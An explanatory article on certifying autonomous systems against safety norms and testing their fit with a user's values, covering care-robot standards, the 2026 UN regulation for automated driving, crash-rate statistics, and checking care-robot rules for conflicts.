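# Certifying autonomous systems against minimum safety norms and checking whether they fit a user's values

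## Two questions to ask of an autonomous system

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Driverless cars, care robots, self-adjusting insulin pumps and AI assistants are all autonomous to some degree. People judge such systems by asking whether they meet a minimum standard that protects everyone they may affect, and whether they act as a particular user would want.

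An elderly woman might buy a robot to fetch things around her flat. Before the robot goes on sale, a safety inspector reviews its test results. The tests come from a set of methods that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes for personal care robots, with test conditions, procedures and pass/fail criteria. Some tests apply to every robot of this kind, and the manufacturer selects the others based on a documented risk assessment. One test measures the voltage on parts that a user can touch, which the owner has no means of measuring herself. The robot passes. A month later, its owner judges it on other things. She likes that it brings her tea at the right hour, but it also comes into the bedroom without waiting for an answer and tidies away letters she has not read yet. She would prefer a slower robot that left the letters alone, a preference the inspector had no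 reason to consider.

### Terms

ISO 13482, the safety standard for robots like this one, defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks from current state and sensing, without human intervention (ISO, 2014). Autonomous systems vary a good deal in how much they decide for themselves. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi et al., 2020) compares a robot vacuum cleaner that only crosses a room and avoids obstacles with one that can also schedule its cleaning around the household's day. The paper calls this difference the scope of autonomy. The vacuum cleaner that sets its own schedule makes more decisions that its owner could disagree with.

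A minimum safety norm is a requirement that every system of a given type must meet, whoever uses it. The type has to be settled early because it determines which rules apply. ISO's (2019) guidelines on applying the standard class a mobile robot that fetches and carries in a home as a "mobile servant robot", but the same machine counts as a robot for industrial use when it carries parts to an assembly line.

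Certification is a formal finding, by an authority or a body it recognises, that a system meets stated norms. Fisher and colleagues stress that this is a legal assessment more than a scientific one, and that it usually relies on outside review. It serves the same purpose for autonomous systems as for chainsaws and surgeons. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) write in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* that certification confirms that the manufacturer has taken all necessary steps to avoid or minimise foreseeable risks. It does not guarantee that nothing will go wrong.

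A third party is a person the system can affect who neither chose nor uses it. ISO's definition of a user includes both the person who operates the robot and the person who benefits from it. The woman in the flat is both, while her grandson playing on the floor is a third party. The 2014 standard still covers him because it aims to protect humans, whether or not they are customers, as well as domestic animals and property.

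Value compatibility is how closely a system's behaviour matches what a particular user wants, all things considered. Computer scientists make this precise using policies and reward functions. A policy is the rule a system uses to pick an action in each situation, and a reward function assigns a number to each situation according to how good it is for someone.

A scene from *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) shows how the two questions fit together. Water has spilled in a hallway, and a woman is crouching against the wall in tears. A robot can mop the floor or try to comfort her. Suppose it has time for only one, and one owner gives mopping 5 points and comforting her 2, while another owner reverses the numbers. The same robot, with a policy of mopping, then scores 5 with the first owner and 2 with the second. A safety inspector may have no grounds to prefer either action, because Han and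 colleagues screened their scenes to remove actions that overlooked a major safety concern.

### How the two judgements differ

A certificate concerns one system and holds for all its users. The robot's certificate stays valid if the flat gets a new owner, but someone has to reassess the robot if the manufacturer redesigns its arm. The certificate holds only for the uses it covers, because under ISO 13482 whether a risk is acceptable depends on the application and the intended use. For example, a certificate for carrying trays does not cover carrying people.

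A compatibility test instead starts from one user's values, and she can apply it to many systems. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) describes a kind of "driver's test" in which an algorithm turns one person's reward function into a short set of questions. A robot should pass only if its policy is, in every situation, within a set tolerance of the best possible policy under that reward function. The same questions work for any robot that meets the method's assumptions, but a user with different values needs a new test.

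The judgements also tend to produce different kinds of answer, though both can be pass-or-fail. Safety norms set a threshold. ISO asks for risks reduced "to an acceptable level", and a robot that clears that level by a wide margin gets the same certificate as one that barely clears it. A buyer choosing between robots wants a ranking, because she will take only one home. Policy evaluation can provide one by estimating how much reward each robot would earn on her scale. Brown and colleagues deliberately give up the ranking and test only whether a robot is aligned with the person, because a yes-or-no answer takes far fewer questions. Their test also has a threshold, but its tolerance is set on one person's scale and doesn't protect anyone else.

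The authority behind the two standards also differs. Anyone can obtain ISO 13482, and ISO opened the draft second edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), to comment and voting between August and November 2024. A user sets her own standard, which she need not justify to a committee and may never have written down. Charisi and colleagues see room for both. In their account, regulators set overall requirements, designers may add stricter codes that do not contradict them, and the user may then enter her own ethical preferences, as long as they stay within what her society considers ethical and legal.

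### Four possible results

Because the judgements rest on different standards, a system can pass one and fail the other.

| Result | Everyday example |
|---|---|
| Certified and suitable | A robot that has passed its safety tests brings an owner her tea when and how she likes it. |
| Certified but unsuitable | The same model goes to a man who wants no camera in his bedroom, and it keeps coming in to look for cups. |
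| Suitable but uncertified | An engineer builds a fetching robot for his father from hobby parts. The father is delighted with it, and nobody has tested its brakes. |
| Neither | A cheap robot tips over when its tray is full and ignores half of what its owner asks. |

Some evidence suggests that the second result could be common. Han and colleagues gave ten vision-language models (AI models that take in images and text, and that roboticists use as planners) 8,707 household scenes, each with several plausible actions that served different values. By default, the models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines, and to pass over actions that protected privacy. When the researchers told the models to prioritise a value that went against these defaults, the models chose the wrong action about 80% of the time on average. An owner who cares most about privacy might therefore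 tell her robot so and see little change. The study tested how the planners choose, using synthetic images and lists of written options, with scenes and value labels supplied by other AI models. A finished robot might behave differently in a real home.

A certificate also covers only what its standard addresses, and the user is left to judge the rest. *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025), a study of robots meant to support wellbeing, notes that the 2014 standard does not appear to address psychological and emotional safety. A robot that leaves a child miserable could therefore be certified and still be unsuitable. Later editions can cover more. The 2024 draft has a subsection on mental stress and new clauses on cybersecurity and data protection, and by June 2026 the second edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, had reached a final draft in its approval phase. Once a standard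 covers data protection, a robot that leaks pictures of the bedroom violates the standard as well as the owner's values.

A robot may be "suitable but uncertified" because it failed its tests or because nobody tested it, and the two cases call for different responses. The engineer's robot may be safe. *Who Owns The Robot?* points to a gap in the regulation of robots in private homes, so an owner could well be content with a machine that no authority has examined. The father can accept that risk for himself but not for the neighbour who comes in with a key, and minimum safety norms usually exist to protect people in her position. Even certification may give such people little protection. *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces* argues that the 2014 standard lacks requirements to protect pedestrians and bystanders when personal care robots operate in public.

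### Whether meeting the user's intent is a safety matter

Heidy Khlaaf, then at the security firm Trail of Bits, argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) that safety and alignment are different, though many people who work on AI use the terms almost interchangeably. Khlaaf starts from established engineering definitions. A system requirement turns the intent or needs of stakeholders, such as users and developers, into something the system must do. Value alignment means that a system's goals and behaviour match human values. Since intent and needs are themselves subjective human values, alignment is one type of system requirement. Safety means preventing a system from affecting its surroundings harmfully, and engineers look for harm it may do while meeting its specification. A system can therefore do exactly what its makers and users want and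 still be unsafe.

Her example is a driverless car that has to turn. The system requirement is that the car get into the appropriate lane. The safety requirement is that it not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. Only the system requirement reflects the passenger's wishes. The safety requirement is there to protect other road users, and it sets a numerical limit that an inspector can check.

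Khlaaf's practical worry is that developers who equate safety with meeting the intent can skip the risk assessment, which she considers necessary however good the intent is. She argues from definitions and engineering practice in a position paper. Her argument is persuasive on the point that matters most here, that a user's satisfaction is not evidence about how the system affects third parties.

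A defender of alignment can reply that a system may hurt its user because it misreads her. Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023) give a good example in *Safety without alignment*, although they want safety guarantees that do not depend on alignment. They asked ChatGPT for a short program to delete every file in one folder that also appears in another. The program was correct and well explained, but if the file in the second folder is only a link to the one in the first, the program deletes the only usable copy. It follows the request as worded, but the user presumably wanted only to remove duplicates.

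*Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) identifies a robot guiding people to a therapy room as the main physical safety concern, and concludes that the robot needs to recognise each resident's individual condition. A pace that suits one resident could make another fall. ISO's 2014 standard already allows for such cases by requiring manufacturers, when they list a robot's hazards, to give particular consideration to those that could result from its wrong decisions.

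Khlaaf's account can accommodate much of this. She treats harm as a safety matter whether it comes from the intent itself or from a failure to meet it, so the classification depends on the harm. The robot that tidied away the unread letters misread what its owner wanted, but this only annoyed her. If the same mistake had led it to tidy away her heart tablets, the fault would belong in the risk assessment, and the remedy might be a norm that no robot moves medicines unless asked. An inspector could check compliance with that norm without knowing anything about her. Safety therefore depends on meeting the user's intent in some tasks, though meeting it is never enough to make a system safe.

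### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification was right for the purpose. Both apply to everything above. The file-deleting program passes verification against the user's request but fails validation, because the request left out what the user cared about.

The inspector's judgement and the owner's both require verification and validation. A robot may meet every clause of a standard that doesn't adequately cover bystanders, and testing against that standard won't reveal the omission. The owner's test can have the same weakness. Brown and colleagues treat the person's reward function as the ground truth, so if she forgets to mention her letters, a robot can pass her test and go on tidying them.

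Charisi and colleagues describe a range of verification methods. Formal verification proves mathematically, or checks exhaustively, that a model of the system satisfies a stated property. Testing is less exhaustive but covers many more practical situations. They expect full formal verification to be unrealistic for complete, complex systems, though engineers can prove properties of core parts. Systems that learn from data are the hardest to verify. As Khlaaf points out, such a system's design determines how it learns but not what it learns, so an engineer can verify the design and still not know how the robot will behave.

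## Certifying driverless cars under the 2026 United Nations regulation

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body where governments agree on common rules for motor vehicles, adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. They cover automated driving systems, the hardware and software that steer, accelerate, brake and signal in place of a human driver. Most of the requirements are meant to protect third parties, namely pedestrians, cyclists and other motorists.

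### Two instruments and their dates

The Forum adopted two instruments because countries certify vehicles differently. In the European Union, an authority must test and approve a type of vehicle before anyone may sell it, while manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement, which the United States has joined, and each country decides how much of the regulation to write into its own law.

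On 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) formally gave the members of the 1958 agreement six months to object to Regulation 185. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it takes effect at the end of January 2027, except in countries that have objected or chosen not to apply it yet. The global technical regulation has no such waiting period. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) explains in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that the Forum's vote establishes the regulation and each country then starts its own national process. The regulation therefore dates from 24 June 2026, but it binds manufacturers only where a country has put it into law. Neither timetable matches the "roughly one month" that UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave as the expected wait before entry into force.

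Mutual recognition makes the first approval very important. During the drafting, Switzerland's delegate asked whether an authority that receives another country's approval must have the competencies the regulation requires of approval authorities. The British delegate replied that only the authority granting the approval must have them, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry on a website that indexes the Forum's documents. A pedestrian's safety in one country may therefore depend on how carefully another country's authority reviewed the manufacturer's file.

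Regulation 185 applies to passenger cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). It does not cover driver assistance systems such as Tesla's, because a person still supervises the driving. European authorities approve those systems under other rules.

### No unreasonable risk, and a careful driver as the benchmark

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the minimum safety norm in the January 2026 draft requires an automated driving system to be free from unreasonable safety risk and to perform at least at the level of a competent and careful human driver. The first requirement allows some risk to remain, but the manufacturer must show that it is below the level that counts as unreasonable. The draft does not set a number for that level.

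The second half is stricter than requiring a driverless car to match the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Suppose a city's drivers average ten crashes per million miles, and the careful ones average six. A driverless car that averages eight would be safer than the average driver but would still not meet the safety norm.

More specific requirements follow from the general one. Sidley quotes several from the draft: the system's driving must not cause a collision, it must detect and respond to relevant objects and events, and it must try to reduce the severity of a collision it cannot avoid. The system must also obey local traffic rules. Other requirements concern the person inside, but none covers whether that person enjoys the ride. The car must tell a user at once whether an attempt to switch on automated driving has worked.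 If the design relies on someone to take over, the car must check that this person is awake and correctly seated.

Delegates kept editing the text until June. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the last round of edits mostly filled in the regulation's number and renumbered paragraphs. It also changed the specifications for data recording and the requirements on fallback, what happens when the system can no longer drive normally.

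In its comments to NHTSA, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the car industry's main US trade body, objects that the draft neither defines a competent and careful driver nor explains how a manufacturer would show that its system matches one. It quotes NHTSA's admission that the data, methods and metrics for such performance standards "do not yet exist". For now, the Alliance would rather use the absence of unreasonable risk as the standard. It represents companies that would have to meet the regulation, though it also supported ratifying it.

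The Alliance is right that a measure is missing, but its alternative has the same defect, because "unreasonable" isn't quantified either. Removing the comparison with a careful driver would also remove the more concrete half of the norm, since a judge, a bereaved family or an engineer can at least ask what a careful driver would have done in the same situation.

The answer depends largely on which careful driver they have in mind. Suppose a child steps out 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h past a row of parked vans. A driver who takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 28 metres to stop, so the car hits the child. If the benchmark is a person with good reactions, a system that also hits the child has met it. But a more careful driver might have seen the vans and a school gate and slowed to 30 km/h. With the same reaction time and braking,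 that driver would stop in about 13 metres, so a system that hits the child would fail the comparison.

The working group responsible for the regulation has not settled the choice. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed passage for the official guidance that treats the careful driver as a general concept. Under the proposal, manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply this concept, allowing for national differences. They may compare the system with a reference driver, examine its behaviour directly, or combine the two, with no approach presumed better than another. This flexibility means that the manufacturer proposes both the standard and the way to measure the system against it, so the authority has to be able to challenge both.

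### What the manufacturer has to show

Certification starts with the manufacturer, which must run a safety management system: the responsibilities and procedures it uses to control safety in development, production, deployment and afterwards. Independent auditors from inside and outside the company review this system periodically. They might ask who can stop a software release, or how a hazard that a test driver noticed reaches the engineers. The requirements extend to suppliers, because a fault in a purchased sensor is as dangerous as one in the company's own code.

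The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that rules about process set no minimum standard for performance. This is true, since a well-organised company can still build a car that drives badly, but an audit also helps an authority judge how far to trust the manufacturer, which supplies nearly all the evidence about the car. The authority has more reason to trust test results from a company that records its failures and acts on them. The Alliance also complains that the draft left unclear how often audits should happen and what qualifications auditors need. This objection is harder to answer, because an audit by someone who doesn't understand the technology would give false reassurance.

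The manufacturer must also describe the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to drive. These include the area, the types of road and their speed limits, weather, light and other traffic. As with the home robot, approval covers only the stated conditions.

The manufacturer then brings everything together in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use. It contains a description of the system, a safety concept and the argument itself, which consists of claims, reasoning and evidence. The top claim might be that the car poses no unreasonable risk on the streets of a particular city. A claim beneath it could be that the car gives way to people at crossings, supported by 50,000 simulated crossings, a week of track tests with dummies and the logs of a supervised fleet. In the reasoning, the manufacturer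 has to explain why this evidence is enough. A competent reviewer should notice, for example, that if nobody in the simulation ever runs, the 50,000 crossings provide little evidence of how the car would respond to a boy chasing a bus.

The draft required an independent review of the safety case but, as the Alliance notes, did not specify whether the reviewer must come from outside the company. The Alliance wants to allow internal reviewers from a separate part of the organisation, partly because outsiders would see trade secrets. An internal reviewer knows the system better but also has more to lose by rejecting it. In countries that approve vehicles in advance, the authority also makes its own assessment, so an internal review is not the last check.

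Manufacturers must gather evidence from simulation, track tests and real traffic. Simulation can repeat a rare event thousands of times, such as a tyre rolling across a motorway at night, but the reliability of the result depends on how accurately the tyre, the road and the cameras are modelled. A track test uses the real car in simplified surroundings. Driving on public roads is realistic but seldom produces the dangerous situations an assessor most wants to see. Because much of the evidence comes from simulation, the manufacturer has to show that its simulation tools are credible, and the draft's detailed requirements also cover the qualifications of the people who work on them. The authority assesses the test environments too. It may also run its own confirmatory tests, but the draft left this to each country.

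Once the car is on the road, a data recorder must also store safety-related information, protect it against tampering and release it through an electronic interface in a standard format, so that investigators don't have to rely on the manufacturer's account of a crash. A May 2026 proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), set the recording window for images at seven seconds either side of the event. Delegates adopted a revised version.

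The manufacturer must also monitor its cars in service, investigate safety-relevant occurrences, report them to the authorities and use what it learns to correct its list of hazards. The draft's thresholds for serious occurrences included injuries that need medical attention and damage that requires a tow. The Alliance considers both too broad, because buying a bandage at a pharmacy might count as medical attention and a minor bump that disables a sensor can leave a driverless car needing a tow. These criticisms are fair if the reports are meant to count serious occurrences, but with a new technology a regulator may prefer sorting through trivial reports to missing an early sign of a fault that every car in the fleet shares.

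### Why so little depends on pass/fail tests

A traditional vehicle standard might specify the force that a seat belt must withstand, which laboratories can check with a repeatable pass/fail test. According to the session report reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, the co-chair of the group that drafted the new regulations told the Forum in March 2026 that the regulations rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service reporting.

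The reason is the variety of situations a driver meets. Ten road layouts, ten kinds of weather, ten levels of light, ten things a pedestrian might do and ten things another car might do make 100,000 combinations, even without varying the timing or adding a second pedestrian. A test programme can sample only a small part of these, and a manufacturer that knows the tests in advance can prepare its system for exactly those. The European Union reasoned similarly in its earlier rules for fully automated vehicles. Because the systems are complex, it supplemented tests with documents in which the manufacturer demonstrates that its system poses no unreasonable risk to occupants or other road users.

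The drawback of this method is that the verdict depends more on judgement. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that manufacturers must cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations without being told how many are enough, and that no jurisdiction can yet assess safety cases in the depth envisaged in the draft. The second point is more serious, because a safety case provides no assurance if nobody is able to criticise it.

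The Forum has begun to respond to the shortage of expertise. Its working party on automated vehicles set up workshops where authorities and manufacturers can compare how they apply the rules, and the first was held on 15 October 2026. The working party also submitted a guidance document on evidence and interpretation, dated 13 November, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *GTR26 and UN R185 Guidance and Interpretation Document* (2026). Shared guidance should make verdicts more consistent, though authorities will still need people who can find the weak step in an argument.

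### Cars that go on learning

Reassessing a product after each redesign becomes harder if the system can change itself. The Forum's recommendations in GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) state that software updates from AI functions must not significantly modify certified functions unless certification resumes. GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that the expert representing the car industry's international association had already agreed that a new version of AI software relevant to approval needs its own approval.

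On this principle, a manufacturer may collect data from its fleet, train a new version in its own laboratory and submit it for approval. A car that rewrote its own rule for overtaking while in use would be different, because nobody would have assessed the new rule before the car used it around other drivers. Much depends on what "significantly" means, since a small change to following distance could be harmless in one car but cause a pile-up if 10,000 cars made it on the same morning.

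Some systems are hard to assess even when they don't change. In an end-to-end system, a single AI model performs the whole driving task, from interpreting camera images to deciding what to do. Japan's delegation observed in October 2026 that such systems can respond flexibly and depend less on detailed maps. It also noted that investigators may struggle to see how they reach decisions, reproduce their behaviour or find the cause of an accident. It proposed that the working group identify the problems, then discuss possible requirements, and then amend the rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group has until January 2029 to submit its final drafts of the next amendments, so authorities may have to judge end-to-end systems under the current text for some time.

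### What miles without a death can prove

Deaths are rare per mile, so counting them on the road would be a simpler test of driverless cars but would take many miles. Suppose a fleet drives *n* miles and nobody dies. If its true rate is *r* deaths per mile and deaths occur independently, the chance of seeing none is e^(−*rn*). The 95% upper bound on *r* is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving e^(−*rn*) = 0.05 gives *rn* ≈ 3, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

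Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, put the US rate for human drivers at about one death per 74 million miles. If a driverless fleet covers that distance without a death, this shows only that its death rate is probably no more than three times the human rate. Showing that its rate is probably no higher than the human rate would take 222 million miles without a death.

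The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made the same kind of calculation in 2016 and arrived at 275 million miles. That figure is based on the death rate from human driving at the time, and the required distance grows as that rate falls.

| Human benchmark | Deaths per 100 million miles | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|---|
| US rate in RAND's 2016 estimate | 1.09 | 275 million |
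| US rate in Koopman and Widen | 1.35 | 222 million |
| NHTSA's early estimate for 2024 | 1.20 | 250 million |
| UK rate in Koopman and Widen | 0.52 | 576 million |

Good systems can also fail the test. A fleet as safe as the human benchmark has only a 5% chance of completing the required distance without a death. The chance is 22% for a fleet twice as safe and about 75% for one ten times as safe. After one death, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so at Koopman and Widen's US rate the fleet would need to drive roughly 350 million miles in total.

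Injuries are far more common than deaths, so they yield evidence sooner. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In a peer-reviewed paper published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, Kusano and colleagues at the company compared crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, with human benchmarks for the same cities. They found 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse, 92% fewer that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. This is good evidence that the cars injured fewer people where they drove, though the company's own staff did the analysis. The mileage was too low to show whether the cars also had a lower death rate. Even if no one had died, the upper bound would have been 5.3 deaths per 100 million miles, more than four times NHTSA's estimate for human drivers in 2024.

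Koopman and Widen give several reasons to be cautious about extrapolating from injuries to deaths. The formula assumes independent events, but a fleet that shares one computer driver can fail all at once. A faulty update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company withdrew it, and a power cut that knocks out traffic signals could disrupt hundreds of cars in the same hour. After each update, it is also unclear how far miles driven on the old software count as evidence about the new.

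It is also difficult to choose a fair human benchmark. A new car on city streets in fair weather should not be compared with the average American car, which in their example is 12 years old and is sometimes driven by a drunk person or on snowy roads. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile varies about fivefold with the type of road alone. Because the average includes careless drivers, even a fair comparison would not show that a system drives like a careful driver.

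Regulators may get earlier warnings from events that fall short of a crash. In October 2026, the European Commission presented research on two possible warning measures, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the time left before a collision if nobody changes course. The researchers tested them on a dataset of human driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, distance scored 0.883 and time to collision scored 0.832 at separating crashes from normal driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Those scores are useful for monitoring, but automated vehicles may get into trouble in ways that human drivers do not, so the measures need testing on automated fleets too.

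### Risk moved onto people outside the car

Driverless cars could reduce total road deaths while increasing deaths among some road users. In a hypothetical city, human drivers kill 40 car occupants and 20 pedestrians a year. Driverless cars that killed 10 occupants and 30 pedestrians would reduce the total from 60 to 40 but increase pedestrian deaths by half. The benefit would go mostly to people who had chosen to travel by car.

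Koopman and Widen argue that the public is unlikely to accept such an exchange, especially if the losers are children, disabled people or others who are already vulnerable. They think a driverless car must be at least as safe as human drivers overall and must also limit the transfer of risk onto vulnerable groups, among other conditions.

They also describe a "risk subsidy." Suppose every driverless car has automatic emergency braking, and most older cars do not. The driverless fleet could then look safer than the average car because of the braking, even if its computer drives worse than a person would in the same vehicle.

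Those who favour early deployment reply that any net reduction in deaths is worth having and that delay also causes deaths. This argument is strong if the only alternatives are to deploy the system as it is or to keep every human driver. Usually, though, the manufacturer can correct the fault, or the authority can limit the car to roads where the fault does no harm. A minimum safety norm also does little to protect a pedestrian if the authority can offset the risk to her against gains in passenger safety.

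In principle, the UN norm protects pedestrians better than a simple comparison of death rates would. A careful driver gives way to pedestrians at a crossing, so a system that put them at more risk than a careful driver does would fall short of the norm, even if it saved enough passengers to reduce total deaths. The traffic rules also give pedestrians some of this protection, and an annex lists the behaviour of pedestrians and cyclists as relevant to the driving task.

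In practice the answer depends on whether anyone checks the risk to each group of road users separately. Neither NHTSA's outline of the draft nor Sidley's summary mentions a duty to show that no group is worse off. A 2020 European Commission ethics report recommended that no category of road user should face a greater risk of harm, even if total harm falls. An authority could ask for figures on each group when it assesses a safety case, and the careful-driver benchmark gives it grounds to do so. If it does not, a higher risk to pedestrians may first appear in the in-service reports, after some have been hurt.

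Delegates are still deciding what counts as another road user. In May 2026 an expert from Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition. Others noted that the draft already listed animal behaviour in as much detail as cyclist behaviour, and wondered whether cars would have to respond to insects, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The delegates agreed to discuss the question further.

### China and the United States

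China has moved faster to a binding national rule. GlobalAutoRegs reports that its mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, appeared on 30 July 2026 and applies to new types of vehicle from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028. It covers cars, buses and lorries at Level 3, where a person must take over on request, and Level 4, where the system needs no such person within its operating conditions. If the person in a Level 3 car fails to take over, the car must bring itself to a minimum-risk condition, and it must be able to change lanes to do so. China's delegate told the UN working party that the national rule builds on the draft global regulation and adds more detail. That detail should leave less to the judgement of individual assessors, but it may need revising sooner as the technology changes.

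A US performance standard would have to differ from the UN regulation because federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be objective, so that a manufacturer can determine for itself whether its vehicle complies. A safety case does not meet that requirement, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation suggests that NHTSA cover safety cases in a separate regulation on documents and reporting. It wants the standard itself to set measures and acceptance criteria for particular driving scenarios. These would be easier to check than a safety case, but it would again be difficult to choose a list of scenarios that represents all of driving.

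NHTSA is still some way from such a standard. It says it has studied how 81 existing safety standards could apply to automated vehicles, but that work deals more with matters such as unusual vehicle designs than with how well the vehicles drive. In July 2026 it began updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, safety management and the competence of the driving system, and it is taking comments until 31 July 2027. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the UN text into its regulations. Manufacturers that sell in several markets may prepare a UN-style safety case anyway, but no federal authority has to approve it before their cars carry passengers on American roads.

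## Checking a care robot against written rules

The UN regulation leaves much to assessors' judgement because nobody can list every situation a driver meets. A robot that helps one person at home meets fewer, and researchers at the University of York and elsewhere have tried to write rules for its behaviour in them that are precise enough for a computer to check. They call these SLEEC rules, after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms behind them. As *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains, the rules govern how the robot responds to particular circumstances while pursuing its goals, but do not set those goals.

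### From a principle to a rule with exceptions

*From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) works through the example of a robot that helps someone dress at home. The robot has arms, cameras, speech recognition, control of the curtains and a link to a remote support team.

The rule writers start from broad principles such as autonomy, privacy and the avoidance of harm. An engineer can't program "respect autonomy" directly, so they look for a proxy, something concrete that stands in for the principle. The proxies for autonomy are the user's consent and instructions. The rule writers then match each proxy to something the robot can do, since a robot that cannot understand speech cannot act on a spoken refusal. The first resulting rule is that the robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to.

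Next, a group that should include users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and engineers looks for problems the rule could cause. The user might be undressed, so they add an exception that the robot then keeps the curtains closed and tells her why. But a refusal could upset her badly, so they add a second exception that the robot opens the curtains if she is highly distressed, even when she is undressed. At each step the group decides which principle matters most in that situation. It stops when more discussion no longer adds confidence. Townsend and colleagues do not claim that the list of exceptions is ever complete. These exceptions don't cover, for instance, a night when the lights are off and the curtains could be open without anyone seeing in.

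The finished rule has the odd consequence that a user who knows she is undressed and still wants daylight gets it only if she becomes distressed. The group ranked her privacy above her instruction, although the privacy is her own. Another group might have let her decide after a warning.

*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) points out that earlier logical versions of the rule treat "unless" as "or", which causes inconsistencies once a rule has two exceptions. The group meant that the user's distress cancels the first exception, which applies when she is undressed. But under one reading of the logical version, the robot may keep the curtains closed if she is undressed or distressed, and under another, she must be both. The paper therefore restates such rules as a strict sequence, in which each exception has its own action and the next exception applies to that action.

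### Three rules for one robot

Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, apply the method to a prototype that supports people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. Its developers chose its tasks with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. The robot helps to cook a simple pasta dish, and it calls for help after a fall or in a fire. Three of its rules, in plain English, are:

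| When | The robot must | Unless |
|---|---|---|
| A mealtime arrives | tell the user within 10 minutes | the user is busy, in which case it reminds them later |
| The smoke alarm sounds | call emergency support within 2 minutes | (no exception) |
| The user is on the floor | call emergency support within 4 minutes | the user does not agree, in which case it must not call for 4 minutes |

The fall rule expresses respect for autonomy by letting someone who has slipped and feels fine stop the robot from calling for help. Each rule looks sensible on its own, but the set has two faults.

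The first is a conflict. Suppose a man falls at noon and refuses help, so the robot may not call until 12:04. If the smoke alarm sounds at 12:01, the smoke rule requires a call by 12:03, and the robot cannot obey both. More generally, if the ban lasts *D* minutes and the alarm sounds *t* minutes after the fall, the rules conflict whenever *t* + 2 ≤ *D*. Calinescu and colleagues suggest cutting the ban to one minute, which removes the conflict for every possible *t*. (Their table gives the original ban as four minutes and their text as three, but the rules conflict either way.)

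The second fault is worse because the rule treats an unconscious man's silence as a refusal and forbids the call when he needs it most. The remedy is to apply the ban only if the user is responsive. The robot then needs a new capability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a response.

With both repairs, the fall rule requires a call within four minutes, unless the user is responsive and does not agree, in which case the robot must not call for one minute. This is better, but the first repair now protects every refusal for only one minute, even when there is no fire. After that, the rule neither requires a call nor forbids one, so the robot could ring at 12:02 against the man's clearly stated wish, or never ring, and still comply. An exception for smoke alarms would have resolved the conflict while restricting his autonomy less. The three rules also don't require the robot to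 ask again. If he says he is fine and faints two minutes later, the robot doesn't have to call unless its sensors report a new fall.

### How a computer finds the faults

People can find faults like these by reading through three rules, but that stops being reliable with fifty. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) defines the faults precisely enough for software to search for them. The definitions use traces, which are timed records of what happens and what the robot's sensors report. For a set of rules *R*, let *L*(*R*) be the set of all traces that obey every rule in *R*.

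A rule is in conflict if, once it is triggered, the robot cannot obey every rule in the set. Some rules conflict whenever they apply, as when one requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request and another forbids it to open them until 40 minutes after the request. Others, like the fall and smoke rules, conflict only in some situations, where the robot has broken no rule so far but whatever it does next will break one.

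A rule is redundant if removing it leaves *L*(*R*) unchanged. Suppose the robot must acknowledge a request immediately and open the curtains within 20 minutes of acknowledging it. A further rule requiring it to open them within 30 minutes of the request would be redundant. If the 20-minute limit were raised to 40, the further rule would no longer be redundant.

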